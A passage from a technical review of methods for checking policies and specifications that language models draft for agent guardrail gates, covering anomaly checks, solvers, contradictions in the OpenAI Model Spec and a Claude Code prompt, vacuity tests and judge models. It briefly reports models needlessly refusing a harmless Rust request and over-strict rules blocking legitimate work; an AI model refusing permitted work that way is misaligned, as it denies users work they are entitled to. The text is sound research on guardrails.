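For the first two agents, the researchers gave the model a tenth of the scenarios as examples and tested the rules on the rest. They report 95.56 percent "precision" and 70.96 percent "recall" for the robot, but they also describe the first figure as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which is normally called recall. If the labels are right, the rules seldom stopped a safe action but missed about 29 percent of the dangerous ones. If the description is right, they missed fewer than 5 percent. The paper's examples include both missed dangers and needless blocks, so it is unclear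 which were more common.

Wang and colleagues describe errors in the meaning of the rules. Told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. A rule about lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Another rule didn't treat a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. In the rules for code, the model treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive and overlooked similar ones. In the rules for the car, it applied a 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

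An anomaly check would miss most of these defects, because the rules are consistent and can fire. It would catch the ban on pouring, however. Cedar's analyser reports rule sets that deny every request of a certain kind, and an equivalent check here would show that the robot can never pour anything. The developer would still have to decide whether they intended that.

Winston and colleagues gave up on fully automatic translation after trying it in several ways. They worked with the same airline domain as Yu and colleagues, whose policy is 1,242 words long, and needed constraints that a solver could check:

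1. They asked a language model to write the constraints directly. The result had syntax errors, undefined names and incomplete rules.
2. They returned the solver's error messages to the model so that it could repair its draft. This produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code, but it left out many essential constraints.
3. They used AWS's automated reasoning service. It produced about 600 lines, which a judge model estimated to cover 95 percent of the policy, but many rules were too weak.
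4. They gave the AWS service more specific instructions and then reviewed and corrected the constraints by hand, partly by running the benchmark to see which rules let bad calls through.

The undefined names in the first attempt are the oldest kind of anomaly, a condition that nothing can supply, and the solver's own error messages were enough to remove them. The weak rules in the third attempt were harder to notice. One of them had this form:

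booked within the past 24 hours → cancellation allowed

Under the policy, bookings that don't meet the rule's condition can't be cancelled unless another exception applies. But for a booking made last week, that condition is false, so the rule holds whether or not cancellation is allowed. The solver looks for any consistent set of values, finds one in which cancellation is allowed, and permits the call.

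Under the 1992 taxonomy, this is a gap, because the rules give no outcome for last week's booking. A solver can find it before deployment by testing "cancellation allowed" and "cancellation not allowed" separately for that booking. If the rules are consistent with either outcome, they don't determine which one applies. The same draft would be harmless in Cedar, where the gate blocks anything that no rule permits. Whether an omission is dangerous therefore depends on both the draft and the gate's default.

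With the corrected constraints, invalid calls fell from about half to 29 percent of the agent's database changes. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate rose only slightly, though it became more consistent across repeated attempts. The 29 percent isn't comparable with the 2.6 percent for NOMOS, because the two groups used different agents and different definitions of a bad call.

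### Whether the old checks carry over

The case for using the old checks on machine-drafted rules depends on three claims: anomalies in human-written rules often indicated errors, models make the same kinds of structural mistakes as people, and tool schemas now supply the declarations that the checks need.

The evidence for the claim about human-written rules comes mainly from the five finished systems that Preece and Shinghal checked. It is strongest for the simplest checks, such as checks for conditions that nothing can supply. These simple checks are also the most similar to what NOMOS does.

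The claim about models holds for half of the 36 defective candidates that Yu and colleagues counted. Of these, 18 had defects with an older equivalent: 4 circles, 5 conditions that nothing could clear and 9 missing arguments. The other 18 were 13 wildcards and 5 misplaced demands for confirmation, and a developer who ran only a checker from the 1990s would have missed them, even with all the facts about the tools. The count doesn't cover subsumed rules or gaps, because Yu and colleagues didn't search for them, and the fixed vocabulary ruled out misspelt conditions.

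Tool schemas supply some of the declarations. They list the tools and their arguments, which step 6 needs, and developers have to write them anyway so that the agent can use the tools. Expert-system developers had to compile such lists specially. But a schema doesn't normally specify that finding a customer's ID counts as authentication, or that an order can't be both pending and delivered. People prepared the tables with this information for NOMOS, just as people declared impermissible sets for COVER. τ²-bench labels the tools that change records, but a company's own tools may lack such labels. A schema may also define an amount as a number without specifying dollars or cents.

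The old checks still apply, but they need to be supplemented with new checks and some human preparation. A more serious objection is that the old checks may matter less as models improve. A stronger model might make few structural mistakes and still misunderstand the policy, so no anomaly check could find most of the remaining errors. Suppose one draft has 30 structural errors and 10 errors of meaning, and a better model's draft has 3 and 8. A perfect structural checker would find 75 percent of the errors in the first draft but only 27 percent in the second.

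Yu and colleagues had a commercial frontier model compile an airline's policy into rules, at a cost of $1.02. Of the 91 candidate rules, 6 used an argument that their tool lacked, and a check rejected them. The finished rules still wrongly required authentication for all 14 airline tools, which would have blocked every call because the airline has no way to authenticate a customer. NOMOS repeats most of its checks when the gate loads a set of rules, and this second run removed the requirement.

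A rule needs support from at least three of the five runs, so the bad authentication rule probably came from three or more candidates. That would make at least 9 of the 91 candidates defective, or about 10 percent, compared with 37 percent for the smaller model. This fits the first half of the objection, although it is a single comparison on one policy. But the number of structural faults is a poor guide to their harm, since one fault alone would have stopped the agent from doing anything. The checks take milliseconds, so they are worth running even if they rarely find a fault.

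There is evidence that errors of meaning persist in rules drafted with language models. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate whose decision procedure comes with a mathematical proof. A language model helped draft the gate's rules, and people corrected them by hand. The proof can't catch errors made at that stage, and two of the rules for τ²-bench are stricter than the benchmark's policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which has a model turn policies into workflows for agents, warns that the workflows may copy errors from the policy or add restrictions it doesn't support, so it calls for the policy's owners to review them.

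One NOMOS rule wrongly blocks cabin changes on basic economy bookings. The policy says these flights can't be modified, but its clause on cabins lets customers change cabin on the same flights, even from basic economy. The airline uses the same tool for both kinds of change, so the rule blocks both. The rule passed the static checks, and replay didn't flag it. Comparing it with the hand-written rules didn't reveal the error either, because their author had made the same mistake. Yu and colleagues found it only when they gave a judge model the full policy and the conversations, then examined the calls on which the judge and the gate disagreed. At least four of the refusals they examined were wrong.

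## Contradictions in the written policy before it is formalised

The airline's policy makes sense if the clause on cabins is an exception to the clause on basic economy flights. Suppose the airline had instead written that basic economy bookings can't be changed in any way and that every customer may change cabin. The policy would then contradict itself, and so would an accurate translation. Correcting the translation wouldn't resolve this, because someone would first have to decide what the airline wants.

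### Tracing a contradiction to its source

*LTLGuard* describes a program that translates requirements into logic. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives a small example of requirements that clash:

- Every request must be granted.
- Requests will not be granted.
- Some request will be made.

Two rules that require conflicting responses to a request can't both hold once someone makes that request. Without the assumption that someone does, the rules are consistent, because both hold if nobody ever makes a request. A check for conflicts therefore looks for a case in which both rules apply.

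An unnoticed contradiction can make a solver useless. VERIMED, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), translates a whole set of requirements into one logical model, M. To test whether a claim φ follows from the requirements, the solver tries to satisfy:

M and not φ

To test whether a claim φ follows from the formalised policy M, a solver checks whether M and the negation of φ can both be true. If they can't, φ follows. But if M contradicts itself, nothing can satisfy it, so the solver will confirm every claim, including both "this refund is allowed" and "this refund is not allowed". The policy therefore has to be checked for contradictions before any claim is tested against it.

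A contradiction in the logic can come from the policy or from the translation. A translation error can also hide a contradiction in the policy. One version of LTLGuard made such an error on two wordings of the requirement that requests will not be granted. It translated each sentence correctly but joined the results with "or" instead of "and", so the solver could satisfy the formula even though the requirements contradict each other.

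To find the source of a contradiction, a developer needs to know which sentence each rule came from. Palumbo and colleagues split a policy into numbered requirements and link every generated rule to a number. The developer can then take the solver's witness, a situation in which the rules conflict, and check what the two original sentences require in that situation. If the sentences also conflict, the fault is in the policy text. If a solver reported that a basic economy customer both may and may not change cabin, the translation must have lost the exception, because the cabin clause in the airline's actual policy covers basic economy.

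Repeating the translation can also help show whether a conflict comes from the policy or from the translation. VERIMED translates a requirement five times independently and uses the solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver returns a value on which they differ, such as a temperature of 40°C, and a language model rewrites the sentence to settle that case. By the same logic, a conflict that appears in only one of five translations is probably a translation error, while one that appears in all five more likely comes from the text. Agreement isn't proof, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, the airline rule that required an impossible login survived a vote among five runs.

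### Whether to translate at all

Some researchers would rather check the text directly. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that translation loses meaning because formal languages flatten the differences between "may", "should" and "must", along with defaults and exceptions. One sentence they examined states that code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". If a translator drops "typically", every piece of broken code becomes a violation, but if the translator treats the sentence as advice, no code can violate it.

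Some logics can express defaults, including the nonmonotonic ones for which researchers adapted the anomaly checks in the 1990s. But a default in logic needs a list of what overrides it, and the word "typically" doesn't provide one. The translator has to invent the list, and the solver treats it as part of the policy.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) offers some evidence from programming, comparing two ways of judging whether code meets a written requirement. In one, a language model wrote a formal specification and a verifier checked the code against it. In the other, a model reasoned in ordinary language. The formal method was less reliable and rejected many correct programs, mainly because the generated specifications were often unfaithful to the requirement or impossible to verify. According to the paper, formal verification gives stronger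 evidence when the specification is faithful.

A solver considers every case that the logic covers, whereas a language model reading a policy may miss cases and may also report contradictions that a nearby sentence resolves. The argument for keeping the text therefore depends on how many of the model's reports are right.

### Auditing the OpenAI Model Spec

Xie and colleagues tested this on the OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Despite its name, it is written in ordinary prose. Its sections have five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and higher levels override lower ones. Their program, VeriSpec, works as follows:

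1. It splits the document into rules. Each rule records its authority level, when it applies and what behaviour it requires, all in English. Existing annotations in the document marked 279 rules, and an AI coding tool marked 126 more, for a total of 405.
2. It attaches the context needed to interpret each rule, such as examples, exceptions and advice on trade-offs from elsewhere in the document.
3. It groups rules that have the same authority level and deal with related topics. The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, most of which concern unrelated behaviour. Sorting them by 45 topics and merging small groups leaves 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
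4. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searches each group five times for inconsistencies.

For two rules, write A1 and A2 for their authority levels, P1 and P2 for the conditions under which they apply, Q1 and Q2 for the behaviour they require, and C for their combined context. The rules are inconsistent if there is a possible situation s such that:

A1 = A2, and P1(s, C) and P2(s, C) are both true, and no response satisfies both Q1(s, C) and Q2(s, C)

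This resembles the definition of a conflict between formal rules, with the situation as the witness. But the language model judges which behaviours are incompatible, so nobody has to declare impermissible sets. The context can also remove an apparent conflict, for example by stating an exception.

The model carries a burden of proof. It may report a pair of rules only if it supplies three things:

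- a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response could satisfy both
- an argument that the context doesn't resolve the clash

VeriSpec made 13 distinct reports. Two reviewers separately examined each one, discussed any disagreements, and confirmed five (38.5 percent). OpenAI's developers responded positively to those five and began discussing them internally.

In one confirmed case, a user supplies code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. One rule forbids changing any aspect of a text that the user didn't ask to change. Another, in a different section with the same authority level, says that code should typically be executable. If the model leaves the error, the code won't run, but if it fixes the error, it makes a change the user didn't request. It can't explain the problem outside the code either, because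 the guidance for such tasks rules out commentary. The document gives neither rule priority. The word "typically" arguably allows the model to return the broken code, so even a confirmed contradiction can depend on how strictly someone reads the text.

Xie and colleagues also tried five simpler methods, again with Claude Opus 5 and five attempts each:

| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Total cost |
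|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |
| Same groups, no burden of proof | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| Rules grouped by section of the document | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| Original text, one section at a time | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |

The burden of proof made the largest difference. Without it, a reviewer would read about 74 reports for each real contradiction, compared with fewer than three for VeriSpec. The context resolved most of the false reports. Grouping by topic also mattered, because the section-by-section methods found only one contradiction, and both of its rules were in the same section. One rule requires obeying local law and the other requires telling users about any legally required omission, so they clash if a law forbids mentioning the omission.

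The difference between five confirmed cases and three is too small to show that the burden of proof helps a model find more contradictions. Nobody knows how many contradictions the document contains, so the detection rate is unknown. VeriSpec checks only for clashes between two rules at the same level, so it would not report a case where a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one that OpenAI would have wanted to prevail.

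### Company policies and privacy policies

Context matters just as much when the clashing rules are in different documents. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks collections of workplace policies and contracts. One collection, from a local government, has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. To narrow these down, a language model takes each clause and writes an imaginary one that would contradict it. For a clause forbidding leave in an employee's last two weeks, the model writes one permitting such leave. The program then searches for real clauses that resemble the original or the imaginary one.

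This left about 31,000 pairs, of which a small, fast model kept 490. GPT-5.1 then judged each pair, either alone or with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair. Including the surrounding clauses reduced false alarms from 29 to 5 and lowered the number of contradictions found only from 81 to 76 out of 100. The extra clauses helped mostly because policies often state a general rule in one sentence and its exception in the next. When other models were asked to find contradictions in entire documents, they found over 90 percent of those within a single document, but fewer than 14 percent of the contradictions they reported were real.

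The researchers had written those 100 contradictions themselves and planted them in real policies, so real ones may be harder to find. Even among the planted ones, the models found only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents, compared with 82 to 94 percent of those within one document. CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in a university's regulations and two in a US Defense Department personnel manual. For instance, two university policies require differently named forms for the same report of discrimination.

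Older tools for privacy policies take a more formal approach. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes PolicyLint, a 2019 tool that reduces statements about data collection to four parts (actor, action, data object and entity) and looks for nine kinds of contradiction between the statements. It can use the fact that an email address is personal information to detect that "we do not collect any personal information" contradicts "we collect your email".

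In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran PolicyLint on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all in one policy and all false. They then gave the same policies to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with a short prompt and a detailed one. The four combinations produced 120 reports of contradictions, of which 18 were correct.

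As with VeriSpec, stricter instructions produced more accurate reports. With the short prompt, 4 of GPT-5.2's 44 reports were correct (9.1 percent). With a precise definition of a contradiction, 5 of 19 were correct (26.3 percent). Of the 18 contradictions, 15 were each found by only one combination of model and prompt, so a single run would have missed most of them.

Some of the 18 contradictions are debatable. TikTok's policy rules out sharing data for one kind of targeted advertising, but elsewhere allows sharing it with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues counted this as a contradiction because "advertising" might include the targeted kind.

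PolicyLint's weak point is turning sentences into structured statements, which current language models do better, so its failure is little evidence against solvers. Aryal and colleagues recommend using language models for passages that need interpretation and fixed rules for simple checks. Fixed rules take very little computation, and developers can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it.

### Contradictory instructions to coding agents

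Some contradictions are so plain that a program could find them without a language model. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, looked for contradictions in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives an agent. The longest was a 1,490-line prompt for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and labelled each with its topic and whether it requires, forbids, advises or informs. He found 21 problems:

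- 4 direct contradictions
- 13 rules that the prompt repeats in slightly different words
- 2 unclear priorities
- 2 hidden dependencies between sections

The direct contradictions concerned TodoWrite, a task-list tool. Under one part of the prompt, the agent had to "ALWAYS" use it, but under the instructions for saving code changes, it was to "NEVER" do so. Mason calls this a critical contradiction, but a reader could treat the narrower instruction as an exception. A checker that considers context, as VeriSpec does, might not report the conflict.

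The repeated rules were consistent, but posed the same risk as DISPLAN's redundant rule if someone later changed only one copy. Mason estimates that a program could detect 20 of the 21 problems by comparing topics and types of instruction. The other was a "dead zone" in which one section restricted the tools for editing files and another forbade the obvious alternative. The program would still need the topics and types to be labelled, which Mason did by hand. Nobody else has labelled the same prompt, so the number of problems he missed or misjudged is unknown.

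Mason also asked a series of language models to read the prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting. They made 152 observations for $0.27. In October 2026, he corrected three statements about this part of the study:

- He had said that each search ended only after three models in a row saw no point in continuing. This was true only for Claude Code, and the other two searches stopped after one.
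- He had said that people reviewed the observations and that different models confirmed them. He had recorded no verdicts, and the instructions told each model not to repeat earlier observations, so no precision figure exists.
- He had concluded that different models find different kinds of problem. This is now a hypothesis, because the instruction not to repeat anything could have produced the same pattern with a single model.

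*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a simple automatic check for conflicts in similar files, in which developers give instructions to coding agents. The check reported 28 conflicts, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 (57 percent). In one file, two instructions gave different folders for the same new component.

### Looking for disagreement between models

Another way to find faults in a written policy is to see where models behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as social equity and business effectiveness. Twelve models answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, described possible answers on a scale for each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour).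 The researchers then used these scales to score the actual answers automatically. The disagreement on a request was:

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores

Three of the twelve models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models, including o3, which was also a judge, complied with the Model Spec. All five broke it in 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement, and in 0.7 percent of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could comply. In some cases, they found that the instruction to "assume best intentions" clashed with the restrictions on dangerous information. If someone who may be a researcher asks a risky question, a model breaks the restrictions by answering and fails to assume good intentions by refusing.

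Xie and colleagues object that this signal can produce both false positives and false negatives. Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the document, such as differences in training or ability, and outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec, if any, shaped a given model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, the disagreement came from a mistake by some models, which refused a harmless request for code in the programming language Rust, apparently because it involved a feature called "unsafe".

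Searching only for disagreement between models will miss a real contradiction in the policy if every model resolves it in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals follow the Model Spec's principles on accuracy but break its instruction to present any point of view.

Zhang and colleagues accept that gaps in the document may not be the only cause of the differences. Their judges also agreed only moderately about what complies, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing which passages to examine than for proving that they contain a contradiction. It can also reveal vague wording that VeriSpec would miss, because a rule can be vague without contradicting another.

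### Whether contradictions on paper matter in use

People or models that follow a contradictory policy may never meet a case in which its rules clash, or may handle it sensibly when they do. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, tested this on agent skills, packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular tasks. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, and about two-thirds of the skills contained at least one. Some were between two documents, and others between a document and the code or between the skill and the computer it runs on.

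They then built 49 tasks, each designed to trigger one inconsistency from a real skill. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with a minimally repaired one, which gave 441 pairs of runs. A program checked the results and calculated the share of its checks that each result passed:

| Model | Score, original skill | Score, repaired skill | Runs that followed the fault into failure | Runs that recovered |
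|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 44 of 147 | 40 of 147 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 35 of 147 | 33 of 147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 18 of 147 | 82 of 147 |

The agents read the skill in 97.1 percent of runs, so the differences came from what they did next. Outcomes also varied with the kind of fault. Of the 97 runs that failed after following a fault, 41 involved documents that described something the code didn't do. When the documents and the code directly contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases, meaning they triggered the fault but still passed the relevant checks.

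These results partly support the objection. The number of inconsistencies in a skill poorly predicted the harm they did, and in 28 of the 103 pairs in which both versions failed a relevant check, the repaired skill did worse. But the tasks were built to trigger the faults, so they can't show how often the faults would cause problems in ordinary use. Agents also don't always recover when they notice a problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents followed outdated written rules even when they recognised that the code contradicted them.

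The objection is weaker for a policy that someone will translate into rules for a gate, because a gate can't recognise a contradiction and work around it. If the airline's policy both allowed and forbade a cabin change, and the translation kept both clauses, a gate in which prohibitions override permissions would refuse every request for that change.

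## Comparing a specification with what its author meant

Even if a written policy is consistent, its formal version can say the opposite. Suppose a shop wants to refund unopened items and refuse opened ones, and a model drafts these two rules:

- If the item is opened, refund.
- If the item is unopened, deny.

The two rules get every decision wrong, but a checker would report no problems. Neither rule is redundant, because without it some items would have no outcome. The rules can't conflict, because no item is both opened and unopened, and they leave no gap, because every item is one or the other. They aren't circular, because neither uses the other's conclusion. Swapping the two outcomes would give the rules the shop wanted, and the checker's report would be the same. The telecom rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills had been inverted in much the same way.

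### Too weak and too strong

Write I for the set of behaviours the author meant to accept, and S for the set the specification accepts. The specification is faithful if S = I. It can fail in two ways:

- It is too weak if S contains a behaviour that is not in I, so it accepts something unwanted.
- It is too strong if I contains a behaviour that is not in S, so it rejects something wanted.

A rule that permits refunds only under $500 is too strong if the company meant to include refunds of exactly $500. A rule that leaves out the receipt requirement is too weak. Each of the shop's two reversed rules is both too strong and too weak.

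Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the difference with a small programming task. A program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the leftmost position of that number, or −1 if it is absent. Positions start at 0, so in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 the right answer for 20 is 1. The specification has a precondition, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition, which describes correct outputs. Each part can be wrong in either direction:

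| Fault in the draft | What it gets wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires every number to be larger than the last | Rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Too strong |
| Precondition doesn't require a sorted list | Accepts 3, 2, 3 | Too weak |
| Postcondition doesn't allow −1 | Rejects −1 as the answer for 24 | Too strong |
| Postcondition allows any position that holds the number | Accepts 3 as the answer for 20 | Too weak |

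All four drafts are well-formed, as language models' drafts usually are. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that leading models' translations into temporal logic are well-formed more than 90 percent of the time but often miss the intended meaning. The gap was widest on a benchmark of planning problems, where GPT-4o wrote valid code for 96.1 percent of the problems but only 24.8 percent of its translations were equivalent to the reference version. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 percent equivalence.

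The exact figures are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty grade to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims. But their warning that checking a plan against a wrong specification gives "false assurance" applies to any model.

### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

A requirement can also be true only because the situation it describes never occurs. Logicians call this vacuity, and it is easiest to see in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Two of its symbols are G, "at every moment", and F, "now or at some later moment". Suppose a shop wants a manager to review every refund over $500:

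G(refund > 500 → F review)

The model drafting the rule writes the $500 threshold as 50,000, as if the refund tool used cents. The tool uses dollars, and the shop never refunds more than $2,000, so the condition "refund > 50,000" is always false. The implication is therefore always true, and the requirement holds even if no manager ever reviews a refund.

An anomaly check won't find this fault unless someone has declared the $2,000 limit, because without that limit a refund of $60,000 is an allowed input and would trigger the rule. Engineers can find the fault only by checking the rule against what the system does. They do this with a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system meets a requirement. A model checker returns a run that breaks the requirement if there is one, but most return no explanation when the requirement holds, as Kupferman and Vardi point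 out in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the standard test to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues, which Kupferman and Vardi generalised in 2003. A requirement is vacuous if it holds and some part of it makes no difference to the result. To find out, an engineer replaces each part with "true", then with "false", and runs the model checker again. If no manager ever reviews a refund, the results are:

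| Part replaced | With "true" | With "false" |
|---|---|---|
| refund > 50,000 | Fails, because it now requires reviews to keep happening forever | Holds, because "false" implies anything |
| review | Holds, because "true" always happens | Holds, because it now means that no refund over 50,000 ever occurs |

Replacing "review" never changes the result, so the requirement is vacuous. One of the two replacements in each row would hold in any system, so only the other needs a new run.

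The same idea works on records of a system's behaviour. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check for requirements of the form "if this happens, that must follow", which tests whether the trigger is absent from a recorded run. A company could apply it to an agent's logs. *Bounded Loops* warns that no automatic equivalent exists for the commands and test suites developers use to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. For example, "every test in this folder passes" is true of an empty folder.

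Not every vacuous requirement is a mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some reports of vacuity meaningless. A shop might keep a rule about flagged orders as a safeguard, even though its staff remove those orders before the agent sees them.

Vacuity checks can run automatically because they don't depend on what the author meant. They would not flag the shop's reversed rules, because those rules apply every day. To catch that kind of error, a checker needs a second statement of what the author meant.

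### Labelled examples

The simplest second statement is a list of cases, each with the right decision. The shop could write down that a customer returning an unopened kettle should get a refund, and one returning a used kettle should not. Checking the rules against either case would expose the reversal.

Agarwal and colleagues used this method on a large scale. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and asked models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each. The specifications were for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could try its draft on three sample cases, all examples of correct behaviour.

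A Verus specification is a logical statement, so a computer can't normally run it on an example. The researchers got around this in two steps:

1. They insert the example into the specification and ask Verus to prove that the specification accepts it, or that it rejects it.
2. If Verus can prove neither, they convert the specification into an ordinary Rust program and run that on the example.

A specification passes only if it gives the right answer on every example. Codeforces's official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the bad examples come from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, it becomes an input that the precondition should reject. If the hack is valid and the program under attack gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes an output that the postcondition should reject. On average, each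 problem has about 158 good examples and 76 bad ones. The results were:

| Model | Accepts every good example | Also rejects every bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The study appeared in May 2026, and newer models would probably score higher. The three lowest-scoring models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect trouble with the notation. GPT-5.3-Codex's main problem was writing specifications that were too weak, meaning they allowed behavior they should have ruled out. A test suite with only examples of correct behavior would have overstated its success rate by 19 percentage points.

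GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong specifications usually came from errors in formalizing the problem rather than in interpreting it. When the researchers asked it to write Python programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, it solved 153. One problem was to find pairs of numbers with no common factor, but the model's postcondition required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

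In another problem, the task is to find the best rectangle that a given set of sticks can form. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a definition for comparing two rectangles but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle. COVER, the checker for expert systems, would have reported the equivalent fault in a rule set as an unusable conclusion. Some errors of meaning therefore do produce an anomaly in the specification.

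The method assumes that the labels are right and that the examples include at least one case where the draft differs from what its author meant. Codeforces meets both conditions unusually well, because its contestants compete to find such cases. A company has to write its own examples. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a few dozen examples of each type would reveal most of the failures that their full set revealed, but they couldn't measure how many the full set missed.

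### Deliberately broken behaviour

Bad examples are harder to collect than good ones, but a tool can generate them by introducing errors into a working program. For the search task, it could change a correct program to return the last matching position instead of the first. A postcondition that allows any matching position would accept the broken program, so it is too weak. This differs from the expert-system studies, where researchers planted errors in the rules to measure a checker, because here the errors are planted in the program's behaviour to measure the specification.

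Agarwal and colleagues report that Lahiri and, separately, Endres and colleagues tested specifications in this way in 2024. Hacks provide a similar test, using programs that people got wrong by accident. To test a gate, a developer could take a recorded conversation in which the agent acted correctly, delete the customer's confirmation or change the refund's destination, and check that the gate now blocks the call.

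This assumes that the original behaviour was correct and that each change makes it wrong, but deleting one of two confirmations, for instance, might do no harm. The method also detects only specifications that are too weak. A gate that blocks everything would pass this test by rejecting every broken conversation, so the developer also has to replay the originals to check that it allows them.

### Independent drafts

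A developer without examples can ask for several drafts of the same specification and use a solver to look for a case where they differ, as VERIMED does with its five translations of each requirement. At least one draft must be wrong about any such case. The solver can't determine which, but the developer can ask someone who knows the intent about that specific case. If one draft reversed the shop's rules and another didn't, the developer could ask whether a customer can return an unopened item.

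The drafts must use the same names for the same facts, or the solver can't compare them. The method also assumes that the drafts don't all contain the same mistake.

### Translating back into plain language

A model can also describe a formal draft in plain English, so that someone who doesn't know the notation can compare the description with the policy. This works only if the model describes what the draft says rather than what it expects to find there. If the draft sets a refund limit of 2500 on a tool that counts in cents, a model might well write "refunds are limited to $2,500", which is what the bank wanted, even though the rule limits them to $25.

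A round trip provides a partial check. One model describes a policy, another turns the description back into a formal policy, and a solver compares the result with the original. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which policies written by round-trip generation were equivalent to the correct ones in 45.8 percent of cases for ordinary models and 93.7 percent for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But a successful round trip shows only that the description preserved the draft's meaning. If the original draft is the reversed pair of rules, a perfect round trip will reproduce them, so someone still has to read the description and notice that it is wrong.

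### A language model as judge

Developers often give that job to another model. Agarwal and colleagues tested a judge by showing GPT-5.3-Codex its own specifications, along with the original problems and a few test cases. They left out drafts that didn't compile, which left 527:

| | Right according to the tests | Wrong according to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

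The judge passed 49 of the 191 wrong specifications, or about a quarter. It still lowered the share of wrong specifications from 36 percent of all drafts to 14 percent of those it accepted. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have done better.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that combines a judge with automatic checks. Gemini 3 Pro drafts rules in Cedar. A "hard critic" then uses Cedar's tools to look for bad syntax, unknown names, conflicts and rules that can never apply. A "soft critic", two calls to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the original text. Both critics send their objections back to the drafting model.

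Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written guardrails for 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl's team added some rules that a model had copied from the earlier project's code, then replayed recorded tasks through the gate. In ordinary tasks where the agent had no other guardrails, the gate blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. With the hand-written guardrails in place, it blocked 85 of 86 such runs.

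Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. That may be true, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. But a gate that blocked every change would score 100 percent. The researchers measured coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, so we can't tell from their results whether the rules are too strong. They warn that developers faced with overly strict rules may turn the protection off.

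### Agreeing on a target first

The methods so far examine a draft after a model has written it. AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues describe, settles what the policy must do before anyone drafts it. One of their examples is a musician who shares an album online. Band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and no one may download a track that is under embargo. The system works as follows:

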